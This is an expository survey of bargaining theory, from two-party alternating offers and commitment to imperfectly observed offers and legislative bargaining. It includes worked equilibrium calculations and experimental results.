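# Bargaining among many parties who move at once and cannot verify each other's commitments

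## Bargaining, commitment and looking ahead: the two-party starting point

Bargaining is how parties who would all gain from a deal settle which deal to make. A party is anyone who bargains in their own interest, whether a person, a state, a company or a program. A union and an employer bargain over a wage, two governments over a tariff, and a buyer and a seller over the price of a house. There is usually a range of settlements that every party prefers to no deal, called the bargaining range. Within that range, more for one side means less for the other. Economists model this as a pie of size 1 that two parties must agree how to divide. If they never agree, both get nothing.

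Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, date the formal theory of bargaining to John Nash's work in the early 1950s. In the 1980s economists added time to the theory by modelling a bargain as a sequence of offers and replies. Most of the standard results concern two parties who take turns and see each other's moves. Solving the standard game and then dropping these conditions shows how much the results depend on them.

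### Taking turns

Two parties, Ann and Bob, are dividing a pie. Ann proposes a division, and Bob accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he makes the next proposal a round later, and they keep alternating until one of them accepts. Ariel Rubinstein solved this alternating-offers game in 1982, building on earlier work by Ingolf Ståhl. Ann and Bob's only incentive to settle is that payoffs lose value with delay. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps when it arrives one round later. At δ = 0.9, half the pie next round is worth 0.45 of the pie today.

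If the pie spoils after a fixed number of rounds, we can solve the game by backward induction, working from the last move to the first and assuming that each later mover chooses what is best for them. In the last round, the proposer can keep everything, because the responder gets nothing by refusing (and we assume an indifferent party accepts). One round earlier, the responder knows she can get the whole pie next round, which is worth 0.9 to her now, so the proposer has to offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1. One round before that, the responder expects only 0.1 next round, worth 0.09 now, so the proposer keeps 0.91. A party's continuation value is what it expects to get if this round ends without a deal and bargaining continues. In each round, the proposer offers the responder's continuation value, discounted by one round, and keeps the rest.

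Counted back from the deadline, the proposer's share in each round is 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.181, 0.837, 0.247, and so on, with the swings narrowing around a value near 0.526. In a short game, the split depends almost entirely on who has the last turn. The first proposer's share is within 0.01 of 0.526 only if the game has at least 38 rounds, so finding the answer by brute calculation requires looking many rounds ahead.

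Rubinstein's own game has no last round, and so no last move to start from. What it has is sameness: Ann's position in round 1 is exactly her position in round 3. An equilibrium is a set of strategies (complete plans for every situation) from which no party gains by changing its own alone. In a stationary equilibrium, parties act the same way whenever they face the same situation, whatever happened before. Let x be the share that a proposer keeps in such an equilibrium. The responder will keep x next round, which is worth δx now, so the proposer offers δx and keeps the rest:

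x = 1 − δx, and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ).

At δ = 0.9 Ann keeps 0.526 and Bob accepts 0.474 at once. No other division is possible, even with plans that punish past behaviour, if following each plan must be in a party's interest at every point where that party might have to act on it. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer can get in any such equilibrium. A responder never accepts less than δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. A responder always accepts anything above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. Together these bounds imply that M and m both equal 1/(1 + δ).

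Ann's edge over Bob is about 0.05 of the pie, and it vanishes as δ approaches 1. Differences in patience matter much more. If Ann's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.8, Ann gets (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.714. With the two discount factors swapped, she gets 0.357.

All of this requires visible moves and a known turn order, the rule for who may propose, commit or answer, and when. Bob can compare Ann's offer with his continuation value only if he sees the offer before he answers, and in some games even a slight misreading of the first move can eliminate the advantage of making it. He also has to know whose turn comes next. If Ann made every offer, his continuation value would be zero and she would keep the whole pie. Bob gets 0.474 because he expects a turn to make an offer himself, and if he is unsure whether that turn will come, he does not know which offers to refuse.

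### Naming shares at the same moment

In Nash's demand game, Ann and Bob each write down the share of the pie they demand, without seeing what the other writes. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each gets what they asked for. If they add up to more than 1, both get nothing. The moves count as simultaneous even if one party writes first, because neither sees the other's demand before choosing.

Suppose Ann writes 0.7 and Bob writes 0.3. If Ann asks for more, she gets nothing, and if she asks for less, she gets less. The same holds for Bob, so this is an equilibrium. Any other pair that adds up to exactly 1 is also an equilibrium, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01. There is also an equilibrium in which both demand everything. Each gets nothing, but neither can do better alone, because any positive demand added to the other's demand of 1 brings the total above 1.

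Ann has to guess what Bob will write while he guesses about her, because there is no later move to reason back from. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes the same regress in ordinary haggling, where each side concedes only because it expects the other not to, and concludes that "there is no resting place."

People have proposed ways of picking one equilibrium out of the many. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a solution both from axioms that allow only one outcome in each case and from a model of the negotiation itself. For two identical parties dividing one pie, the axioms give half each, which is also the limit of Rubinstein's division as δ approaches 1. The economist Rasmusen also reaches an even split, using a model in which toughness affects both the division and the chance of a breakdown. Whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown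 and so has less reason to be tough. These are good reasons to expect 0.5, but they help Ann only if she can count on Bob to find them convincing too.

Alternating offers can have many equilibrium divisions, as the demand game does, if the parties choose whole strategies at once and equilibrium is the only test. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that John von Neumann reduced games with many moves to a single stage of this kind in 1928. Bob might plan to refuse anything below 0.9 forever, and Ann might plan to give in. Neither gains by changing plans alone. But if Ann surprised Bob with an offer of 0.85, his plan would have him hold out for 0.9 next round, which is worth only 0.81 today, so he would take the 0.85. Backward induction rules out plans that include a move the party would not want to make when the time came. The requirement that plans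 contain no such moves is called subgame perfection, and Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, presents alternating offers as a beautiful example of its power.

### Tying one's own hands

Bob's threat is empty because he would rather have 0.85. But perhaps he could change his situation beforehand so that he no longer prefers it. A commitment is a step that binds a party in advance to a later action, or makes any other action worse for that party. Schelling claimed that a bargainer's power over an opponent may come from the power to bind himself. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

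In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can say that he will go no higher, but the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so he really will refuse to pay it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept, which puts the outcome at the buyer's end of the bargaining range.

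Few people can find such a bet, but Schelling's other examples are more realistic. In one, a board of directors sends an agent (a person or AI system that acts for someone else, the principal) with a fixed mandate to buy at no more than $16,000. The board cannot meet again for several months, so the agent could not concede even if he wanted to. American negotiators gain the same kind of strength when a law limits what they may offer and Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. Public statements can also make it hard to concede. National representatives make speeches that stir up opinion at home until the public will not accept a concession. Union officials who want $2 where management will offer $1.60 persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less than $2. Management then faces officials who would lose their posts by settling for $1.60.

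When everyone can see commitments and nobody can undo them, the first to commit has the advantage. If Ann binds herself to 0.9 and Bob knows it, he can only accept 0.1 or get nothing. But small changes in the rules can shift the advantage. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) adds commitments to the game in which the parties take turns making offers. Before each round, both parties simultaneously choose the smallest share they will accept, at a small cost. Both then see the choices, and the commitments lapse when the round ends. This swaps the shares that the proposer and responder would get without commitments. The proposer has no use for a commitment, because she could make the same offer without that cost. The responder can work this out, and commits to the largest share that leaves the proposer no worse off than if she waited. As the number of rounds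 grows and the cost of committing shrinks to nothing, Ann gets δ/(1 + δ), or 0.474, and Bob gets 0.526. This result depends on the commitments lapsing after each round.

### Commitments that others cannot rely on

A commitment can be defective in three ways, and it is worth keeping them apart.

The other parties may not see a commitment before they make their own. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter in a culture where an oath binds absolutely from the moment of signing. Ann signs an oath to take no less than 0.7 of the pie and posts her letter. Bob signs the same oath before her letter arrives, and both get nothing. Even if they sign days apart, their moves are effectively simultaneous because Bob doesn't know that Ann has signed. Suppose a lone committer gets 0.7 and leaves the other 0.3, two uncommitted parties split the pie evenly, and two committed parties get nothing.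 There are equilibria in which one party always commits and the other never does, but two strangers can't know who has which role. In the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy, each commits with probability 0.4. Both then commit 16% of the time, and each expects 0.42, which is less than the 0.5 they would get if neither could commit.

A commitment may also fail to bind when the time comes. The seller of the house can offer the man who took the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. If he refuses, she can threaten to sell at $16,000, which would leave him with nothing. Or a negotiator who has sworn to uphold a principle may find, with the other side's help, that it has a second meaning. An event that frees a party from a commitment it tried to make is a loophole. Theorists often treat loopholes as a matter of chance, so that a commitment holds only with some probability. Wolitzky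 (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, describes a variant by Vincent Crawford in which each party demands a share, then learns privately how much it would lose by backing down before deciding whether to do so. If the demands clash and neither party backs down, there is no deal.

Some commitments cannot be enforced, which is mostly a problem with promises. The published version of Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) assumed that the parties could enforce whatever they agreed. Schelling listed cases where they cannot, such as a contractor with no assets to pay damages, a union that cannot bind itself not to strike, and firms whose price agreements no court will uphold. Sometimes nobody can even observe the breach. A man who buys votes in a secret ballot cannot see how anyone voted, so he may have to pay according to who wins. As one remedy, Schelling suggested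 cutting a large exchange into small consecutive pieces, so that neither side risks more than one piece at a time and both have a reason to continue.

A commitment is unverifiable when the other parties cannot check, before they act, whether it exists, what it contains or whether it will bind. A commitment they cannot see is always unverifiable. A commitment with a loophole is unverifiable if they cannot tell whether it has held this time, even when they know the odds that it holds. An unenforceable promise is unverifiable only while they are unsure whether it will bind. If everybody knows that neither a court nor concern for reputation will enforce the promise, there is nothing left to check, and each party can work out what the others will want to do as if nobody had made it.

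A party can benefit when others are unsure whether it will ever give way. Wolitzky explains that even a small chance that a party is committed to never giving way can change a bargain a good deal, because an uncommitted party can pretend to be committed. This uncertainty may also help explain why real bargaining so often drags on, while the parties in Rubinstein's game settle at once. The field studies that Wolitzky surveys found that strikes over union contracts seem to become more frequent and longer as uncertainty about private information grows. They also found more compromise than one would expect if each side held out until the other collapsed, so the theory fits the evidence only partly.

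For any bargain, we can ask how many parties there are, when each one moves, what each can check before acting, and how far ahead each can usefully look. Lookahead is the number of future moves and replies a party considers when it chooses. When Ann and Bob take turns and can see each other's moves, every round up to a deadline matters. Without a deadline, looking one step ahead is enough once they know the continuation value. The demand game has no later moves to consider. If Bob may have signed something that Ann cannot see, she can still calculate as many rounds ahead as she likes, but each round depends on her guess about what he signed.

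## An offer that the other side sees only imperfectly

Ann gained by committing to 0.9 of the pie because Bob could see her commitment, while the two strangers who bargained by letter could not see each other's oaths. In an intermediate case, Bob sees Ann's commitment with some chance of error. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a small chance of error eliminates her entire advantage.

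### A first move that the follower may misread

In Bagwell's example, Ann leads by choosing S or C, and Bob follows by choosing S or C himself. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, reproduces the payoffs, with Ann's first in each pair:

| | Bob plays S | Bob plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Ann plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

S and C stand for the economists Stackelberg, whose firms choose their output one after the other, and Cournot, whose firms choose at the same moment. Ann earns 1 more from C than from S whatever Bob does, and 2 more when Bob plays S than when he plays C. Bob does best by matching her move. If they move simultaneously, Ann plays C, Bob expects this and does the same, and each gets 4. If Bob sees Ann's move before he chooses, she plays S, because she gains 2 when he matches it and gives up only 1 by not playing C. She then gets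 5 and he gets 2.

Now suppose Bob misreads Ann's move with probability ε, say 5%, and that both use pure strategies, which leave nothing to chance. Then there is no equilibrium in which Ann plays S. If there were, Bob would be sure that she plays S, so even if he saw C, he would conclude that he had misread and play S. But if Bob plays S whatever he sees, Ann can get 6 by switching to C. There is an equilibrium in which Ann plays C, because Bob then treats any glimpse of S as an error and plays C, and Ann has no reason to change. The only pure equilibrium is therefore the one from the simultaneous game, with 4 each.

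This argument does not depend on the size of ε, so one misreading in a million has the same effect as one in twenty. Ann still moves before Bob, but looking one step ahead no longer helps her, because his reply depends on what he expects her to do, not on what she does.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which a party picks its move at random with set probabilities. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome that a visible commitment would produce.

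At ε = 0.05, Ann plays S with probability 0.95 in this equilibrium. If Bob sees S, it is almost certainly right, and he matches it. If he sees C, either Ann played S and he misread it (0.95 × 0.05) or Ann played C and he read it correctly (0.05 × 0.95). These are equally likely, so he is indifferent and can play S with any probability q. Ann will randomise only if she is indifferent too. Since playing S costs her 1 and Bob's S is worth 2 to her, her choice of S must raise the probability that Bob plays S by exactly one half:

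(1 − 2ε)(1 − q) = 1/2.

This gives q = 0.444. Bob then plays S with probability 0.972 if Ann plays S and 0.472 if she plays C. Ann earns 4.94 either way, close to the 5 she would get from a visible commitment.

This equilibrium disappears if Bob misreads Ann's move more than a quarter of the time, because his play then cannot respond to hers strongly enough to make S worthwhile for her, even if he always believes what he sees. Turocy's computations give the same threshold. There is also a third equilibrium, in which Ann plays S only 5% of the time and gets a payoff of 4.06.

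### Which equilibrium to expect

Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria, which selects the one that is good for the leader. Their general point extends to larger groups. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that small noise approximately preserves at least one outcome of the noiseless game, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs.

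Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect as a leader who deliberately plays C just often enough to keep Bob uncertain. Suppose Ann means to play S but slips 10% of the time, while Bob misreads her move 5% of the time. When Bob sees C, a slip by Ann is about twice as likely as a misreading, so he should believe what he sees. Ann then does best to aim for S. Bagwell's argument works only if Bob trusts his expectation of Ann's move more than his observation of it.

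Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the prediction on students in Berlin, who played for money in a game with the same structure as Bagwell's. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope, and a draw from 100 numbered chips decided whether the message on the outside was true. Nobody played the same opponent twice.

| Chance of a false message | Leaders choosing S, first round | Leaders choosing S, last round |
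|---|---|---|
| None, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10% noise, most leaders began by choosing C, as Bagwell's argument predicts, but moved toward S with experience. They learned that S worked because followers who saw it replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases across the noisy games. Without noise, the game was so simple that Huck and Müller suspect some later choices of C came from boredom.

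These results are strong evidence against the pure equilibrium as a forecast of what people do, but weaker evidence for the mixed one. In the mixed equilibrium, followers who see C should still play S between a third and a half of the time at these noise levels, and Huck and Müller had too few such cases to test this properly. The followers may simply have believed their messages. They were right to, because in the last round of every noisy session, the share of leaders who actually played C was higher than the chance of a false message.

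Over a longer run, the advantage might still gradually disappear. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, studied Bagwell's game under many models of learning and evolution. They found that almost all of the models allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage, and that many lead only to that outcome. If nearly every leader came to play S, most sightings of C would be errors, and followers who ignored them would do slightly better. Once enough followers ignored the message, leaders would gain by switching to C. But a follower gains very little by ignoring the message when errors are rare, so followers have little incentive to change, and ten rounds may be too few for the effect to appear.

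### Claims of uncertain size

Bagwell's leader has two moves, but a bargainer can usually ask for a little more or a little less. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studies claims made through actions, such as a state building on disputed islands or a factory releasing pollution. The other side must decide whether to tolerate the action without knowing exactly how much the first party has taken.

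In the model, Ann claims a share x of a pie of size 1. Bob receives a reading of x with random error. If he accepts, Ann gets x and he gets 1 − x. If he rejects, both get nothing. Any reading can arise from any claim, though higher readings are more likely after higher claims. Ann can also claim more than the whole pie, up to some limit, and Bob would then be worse off accepting than rejecting. Standard models can leave such claims out because a responder who saw one would always refuse it.

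If Bob saw x exactly, this would be the ultimatum game, in which one party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Ann would claim 1, and Bob, who gets nothing either way, would accept. With noise, Bob has to reject some of the time, even though each party knows the other's preferences perfectly. If he accepted every time, Ann would claim the most she could, and then he would want to reject. Nor can Ann's equilibrium claim be 0.8. Bob would know it was 0.8, accept it whatever his reading, and so give her a reason to claim more. If she claimed more than 1, he would always reject. So the only claim that Bob ever accepts in equilibrium is exactly 1. (Wolitzky's assumptions about the noise also rule out equilibria in which Ann randomises among claims that Bob sometimes accepts.)

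At a claim of 1, Bob is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so he can base his reply on his reading. The follower in Bagwell's game could not do this in a pure equilibrium, because he always had one reply he strictly preferred. In the equilibrium with the fewest rejections, Bob accepts if his reading is no higher than some cutoff, which must make 1 Ann's best claim. If she claims slightly more, she gains a little whenever Bob accepts, but she loses the whole pie whenever the increase pushes his reading over the cutoff. The gain and the loss balance when F = D, where F is the probability that Bob accepts a claim of 1 and D is the rate at which that probability falls as the claim rises.

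If the error follows a normal distribution, Bob accepts 95% of the time at a standard deviation of 0.1, 70% at 0.5, and 38% at 1. (Wolitzky's article gives 0.5 as the variance for the 70% figure, but his equation yields that figure when 0.5 is the standard deviation.) Bob rejects any claim that looks larger than about 1.17 when the standard deviation is 0.1, and any that looks larger than 0.70 when it is 1. With a larger error, increasing the claim has less effect on the chance of rejection, so Bob has to reject more often to keep Ann from asking for more.

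Both would gain if Ann could take a penny less and prove it. Telling Bob that she has done so does not help, because she would say the same whatever she had claimed. A payment that Bob can see helps only if it can be large enough. If Ann can openly pay at least as much as she could ever overclaim, there is an equilibrium in which she takes the maximum, pays back the excess over 1, and Bob always accepts. She cannot secretly take any more, so Bob no longer needs to reject anything.

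The weak point of this account is that Bob rejects claims he knows to be exactly 1 only because he is indifferent. There are always other equilibria, in which Ann claims too much and Bob rejects everything. Wolitzky gives two reasons for preferring the cutoff equilibrium. It approaches the usual result of the ultimatum game as the noise vanishes, and it is close to the only equilibrium if the reading matters slightly to Bob in its own right. A regulator, for example, might care mostly about how a factory was built, but also a little about its first month's emissions, because they predict the second month's. But Wolitzky notes that a different small change gives a different result. If Bob has a private taste for accepting or rejecting, the only pure equilibrium has Ann claiming the maximum and Bob accepting only when his taste for accepting is strong enough. The numbers above therefore depend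 on what makes an indifferent party accept or reject in practice.

Bargains can fail because the responder makes errors in observing the offer. These errors can recur in every round, so they can explain conflict even between parties who know each other well. The usual explanation is that the proposer does not know what the responder would settle for, but if she can revise her demand quickly, she soon finds out and the disagreement ends.

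### Meeting again, with shared or private readings

Ann takes everything in the single encounter. If she and Bob meet repeatedly, he can do much better, but only if she sees the same readings he does.

Suppose they both see the reading after each claim, and that a high enough reading is overwhelming evidence of a high claim. Ann claims, say, 0.6, and Bob accepts unless the reading is over a cutoff. If he rejects, permanent conflict follows with some probability, which keeps Ann from claiming more. If he accepts a reading over the cutoff, permanent conflict always follows. This second threat is needed because Bob gets 0.4 by accepting, so he is tempted to let a bad reading pass. The cutoff is Schelling's trip wire, a line that has to provoke a response when someone crosses it. Wolitzky shows that, if both parties care enough about the future, such plans can support almost any division with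 little loss from conflict.

If only Bob sees the reading, the second threat no longer works, because Ann knows whether he accepted but not whether he should have. If he knew that her claim was 0.6, he would accept it after every reading, so she would raise it. The argument from the single encounter applies again, and Bob accepts only claims of 1. Repetition still makes rejection rare, though all of the benefit goes to Ann. At a claim of 1, Bob is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so he is willing to enforce any cutoff, and a patient Ann will not risk lasting conflict to get slightly more.

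This result covers plans that depend only on what both parties have seen and on Bob's latest reading. Wolitzky left open whether Bob could secure a share through plans that also use private memories. Barton (2026) has since narrowed the question for repeated games with similar information. If what parties want is private to a realistic degree, and their private signals are independent and do not directly affect payoffs, every equilibrium without private randomising relies on public information alone. Barton's result does not cover one possibility Wolitzky raised, in which Ann bases later claims on her own earlier random choices.

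In some conflicts, a party that rejects a claim cannot reverse its decision. Wolitzky proves that permanent conflict then eventually begins with probability 1, whether the readings are shared or private. The chance of rejection cannot fall almost to zero, because Ann could then claim the maximum from that point on and almost certainly face no rejection. If the parties are patient, the conflict can still begin late enough that it barely lowers their expected payoffs.

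### Taking turns with blurred offers

Wolitzky also adds noise to Rubinstein's alternating-offers game. Let Bob reject Ann's demands with probability a, and let Ann reject his with probability b. If each is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, as in Rubinstein's solution, Ann demands

x = (1 + δb)(1 − δ²a) / ((1 + δ)(1 − δ²ab)).

With no rejections this is 1/(1 + δ), or 0.526 at δ = 0.9, as before. If half of Bob's offers fail and none of Ann's do, she demands 0.763 and he demands 0.313, because his turn to propose is worth less to him when his offers often fail.

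In the full model, the noise determines how often offers fail. A party whose demands are easier to read faces fewer rejections, so it can ask for more. Wolitzky proves that each party does better when the other sees its offers more precisely, and when it sees the other's offers less precisely. The game has many equilibria, and his proof covers the best and worst of the stationary equilibria that use cutoffs.

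The chance to make a counteroffer also increases disagreement. With a standard deviation of 1 on both sides and δ = 0.9, each demand succeeds only about 9% of the time, compared with 38% in the single encounter. The proposer loses less from a rejection when more rounds will follow, so rejections must be more frequent to restrain her. By Wolitzky's equations, each party demands roughly three quarters of the pie, and delay destroys about half of it before they agree. Ann can still calculate the continuation values, as in Rubinstein's game, but she can no longer make an offer that is sure to succeed.

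### Who gains from being seen

In the single encounter, Ann's expected payoff is the probability that Bob accepts, so she gains from anything that makes her claim easier to read and would admit inspectors if they reduced the noise. Bob gets nothing however well he sees, so he would not pay for the inspectors. When the two take turns, he prefers to see less. Wolitzky's example is a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive. Its own contracts are clear, and everyone knows that it will not study a counteroffer closely.

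The follower in Bagwell's game would rather not see the leader's move, because he gets 2 if he sees it and 4 if they both know that he cannot. Even a follower without this incentive may choose not to look. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that if the follower must give up a little of his payoff to see the leader's move, the payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the move were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader will do gains nothing by checking. As with noise, the leader's advantage returns if the parties are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that it can also survive among rational parties if the follower chooses how much payoff to give up for a more precise view. In the contests he studies, a mixed equilibrium fully preserves the value of commitment.

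So parties have good reason to make their own offers clear, but often little reason to look carefully at anyone else's. When bargaining is repeated, the responder has a reason to look and to publish what he sees, because shared readings can win him a share that private ones cannot. Yet a firm or government that discovers a hack often prefers to conceal it, since disclosure would force it to decide how to respond. Wolitzky suggests that such victims could deter attacks better by committing to disclose them before any occur, because keeping quiet is easier once a hack has happened.

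## A legislature in which one member proposes at a time

Suppose Ann belongs to a committee of five that has to divide a pie of size 1. Every member sees every offer and every vote. Unlike Rubinstein's two parties, the members don't know who will make the next offer.

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, built the standard model of a legislature in which one member proposes at a time and each tries to win benefits for their own district. In each round, a random draw gives each of the n members an equal chance of being picked to propose a division of the benefits. The others can vote on the proposal but cannot change it. If enough members approve, the bargaining ends. If not, the benefits lose value at the rate δ and there is a new draw, which may pick the same member again.

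### What the proposer keeps

In a stationary equilibrium with δ = 0.9, all five members are in the same position before the draw. If the first proposal passes, their expected shares add up to 1, so each expects 0.2. A member who helps vote a proposal down can expect 0.2 next round, which is worth 0.18 now, so she will approve any proposal that gives her at least 0.18.

If four of the five members are going to approve a proposal, the fifth vote makes no difference, so there are equilibria in which everyone votes to give Ann the whole pie. Theorists usually exclude these by assuming that each member votes as if her own vote decided the result. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) keeps this assumption and lets members commit themselves before the vote.

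Under majority rule, Ann needs two votes besides her own. She offers two members 0.18 each, gives the other two nothing, and keeps 0.64. Under the unanimity rule she has to offer 0.18 to all four and keeps 0.28. For any odd n, the proposer's share is

majority rule: 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

unanimity rule: 1 − δ(n − 1)/n.

These shares are consistent with the expectations we started from. Under majority rule, a member proposes with probability 1/5 and is one of the two partners with probability 2/5, so the member's expected share is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.2.

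Most of Ann's advantage under majority rule comes from her freedom to leave people out. If delay did not reduce payoffs (δ = 1), she would get 0.2 under unanimity, the same as everyone else, but still 0.6 under majority rule. She can replace any partner with another member, so none of them can hold out for more than 0.18. Partners also accept small shares because each of them might get nothing next round. In a committee of 101, Ann would keep 0.55 and each of her 50 partners would get less than 0.01.

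The ban on amendments also helps Ann. Under an open rule, the next member picked can put her proposal to a vote or offer a rival one, so Ann has a reason to satisfy more people. Squintani notes in *Models of Elections* that the proposer's advantage is smaller under this rule, but how much smaller is still in question. Britz and Gersbach (2026) revisited the open-rule version in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

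Under the closed rule, Ann doesn't have to look far ahead, because her share is 0.64 whether two rounds remain or two hundred. In Rubinstein's game with a deadline, the first proposer's share swung with the number of rounds because everyone knew who would have the last turn. In the committee, each member has the same chance of making the last proposal, which is worth the whole pie, so each expects 0.2 from the last round. Each also expects 0.2 from every earlier round, as long as proposers pick partners evenly.

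### Unequal chances of proposing

Under unanimity, a member's expected share equals her chance of proposing. Three members who propose with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 can expect 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 of the pie.

Majority rule can cancel this difference. Each proposer in a committee of three needs one partner and picks the member who will accept the smallest share. If the two frequent proposers expected more than the third member, they would demand larger shares for their votes, and other proposers would leave them out until their expectations fell. In the stationary equilibrium at δ = 0.9, all three expect a one-third share. The member who proposes least is chosen as partner in 81% of the rounds in which someone else proposes, compared with 30% for each of the other two.

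Being left out of other members' coalitions cannot offset a very large advantage in how often a member proposes. If Ann proposes 60% of the time and the other two members 20% each, the others never choose her as a partner, but she still expects a share of 0.45 and they expect 0.27 each. A known deadline also favours frequent proposers near the end, when waiting is worth exactly a member's chance of making the last proposal.

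A good fallback can hurt a member in the same way. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) study a version in which talks may break down after any failed proposal, leaving each member with their own fixed payoff. A member with a higher breakdown payoff always expects more from the bargain under unanimity, but under any weaker voting rule, raising that payoff eventually lowers what the member expects. This happens because the others look for partners who will accept less.

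### Three parties and any division at all

The 0.64 depends on the assumption that members ignore the past. Rubinstein did not need that assumption to get a single division between two parties. But according to the summary in Okbay's *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining* (2012), Avner Shaked showed in 1986 that with more than two parties, every division can be an equilibrium if the parties are patient enough.

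Ann, Bob and Carol bargain under the unanimity rule, and their plans give Carol 0.8 of the pie and the other two 0.1 each. Ann proposes first and would like more, so she suggests 0.3 for herself, 0.3 for Bob and 0.4 for Carol. The plans punish a proposer who asks for more than her planned share. The first of the other two, in alphabetical order, who would get less than half must reject, and from then on the plan gives the whole pie to whoever rejected. Here Bob rejects, because the whole pie next round is worth 0.9 to him today and Ann offered him only 0.3, and Ann gets nothing.

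Ann cannot avoid this by being more generous. If she keeps anything beyond her planned share, the other two have less than 1 to divide, so at least one of them gets less than 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, that party would rather wait for the whole pie next round.

The next proposer has no reason to depart from the plan of giving Bob everything. Suppose Carol proposes next and tries to keep 0.1 and give Bob 0.9. Ann would get nothing from this proposal, so the same rule now rewards Ann for rejecting it. Carol therefore ends up with nothing whether or not she follows the plan. The plans work the same way whether the parties take turns proposing or a draw picks the proposer.

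With only two parties, Ann could always outbid the promised reward. She could offer Bob 0.91, more than the whole pie next round is worth to him, and keep 0.09. With n parties, the others have to share what she offers, so at least one of them gets less than 1/(n − 1). Shaked's construction therefore works if δ is at least 1/(n − 1), which is 1/4 for five parties, so a larger group needs less patience to support any division.

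Even bargaining between two parties can have more than one equilibrium in special cases. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, point out that if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and the discount factor δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. One round's delay then costs a party less than a cent, and a proposer cannot exploit so small a loss because offers cannot change by less than a cent.

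Majority rule doesn't give a unique prediction either. One member can no longer block a proposal, so the plans have to reward enough members for voting it down, which requires more patience. Baron and Ferejohn proved that, with at least five members, any division can occur in equilibrium if δ is greater than (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), a result set out in the class notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011). The threshold for five members is 0.875, so at δ = 0.9 Ann could receive any share in equilibrium, not only 0.64.

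Assuming stationarity excludes these plans, because Bob's reward depends on what Ann did a round earlier. The main argument for the assumption is that without it, all the members have to remember who deviated and who rejected, and agree on what should follow. According to the class notes, this is unrealistic if δ reflects the chance of re-election, since new members may not know the history. Some members would also be indifferent about carrying out the punishment, as Carol was.

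Binmore and colleagues think stationarity is hard to justify in the two-party game, because it restricts what parties believe as well as what they do. If Ann plans to offer an even split but has demanded 60% in every round so far, Bob must still expect an even split next time. Theorists can do without the assumption in the two-party game, but they need it, or something like it, to predict any particular division in a committee. The best reason to accept it would therefore be evidence that people bargain this way.

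### Shares in the laboratory

Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, collected data from the experiments on majority rule through 2018. Their main analysis uses twelve studies and includes only games in which members had equal bargaining power. In many of these studies, every participant entered a proposal, a random draw picked one, and the group voted on it. In a common design, groups of three divided $30 in each of ten games, and participants were paid for one game picked at random.

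The table gives the average share participants asked for in first-round proposals in their sixth to tenth games, when they had some experience.

| Members | δ | Messages before proposals | Predicted share | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | No | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.9 | No | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.8 | No | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.56 |
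| 5 | 1 | No | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.5 | No | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Proposers asked for more than an equal share in every row, but for less than the model predicts. The row for seven members comes from one study with 28 participants. Proposers also hardly responded to the cost of delay. In the model, a 1% rise in δ raises the total that the proposer gives away by 1%. Baranski and Morton estimate a change of about −0.1%, which they cannot distinguish from zero.

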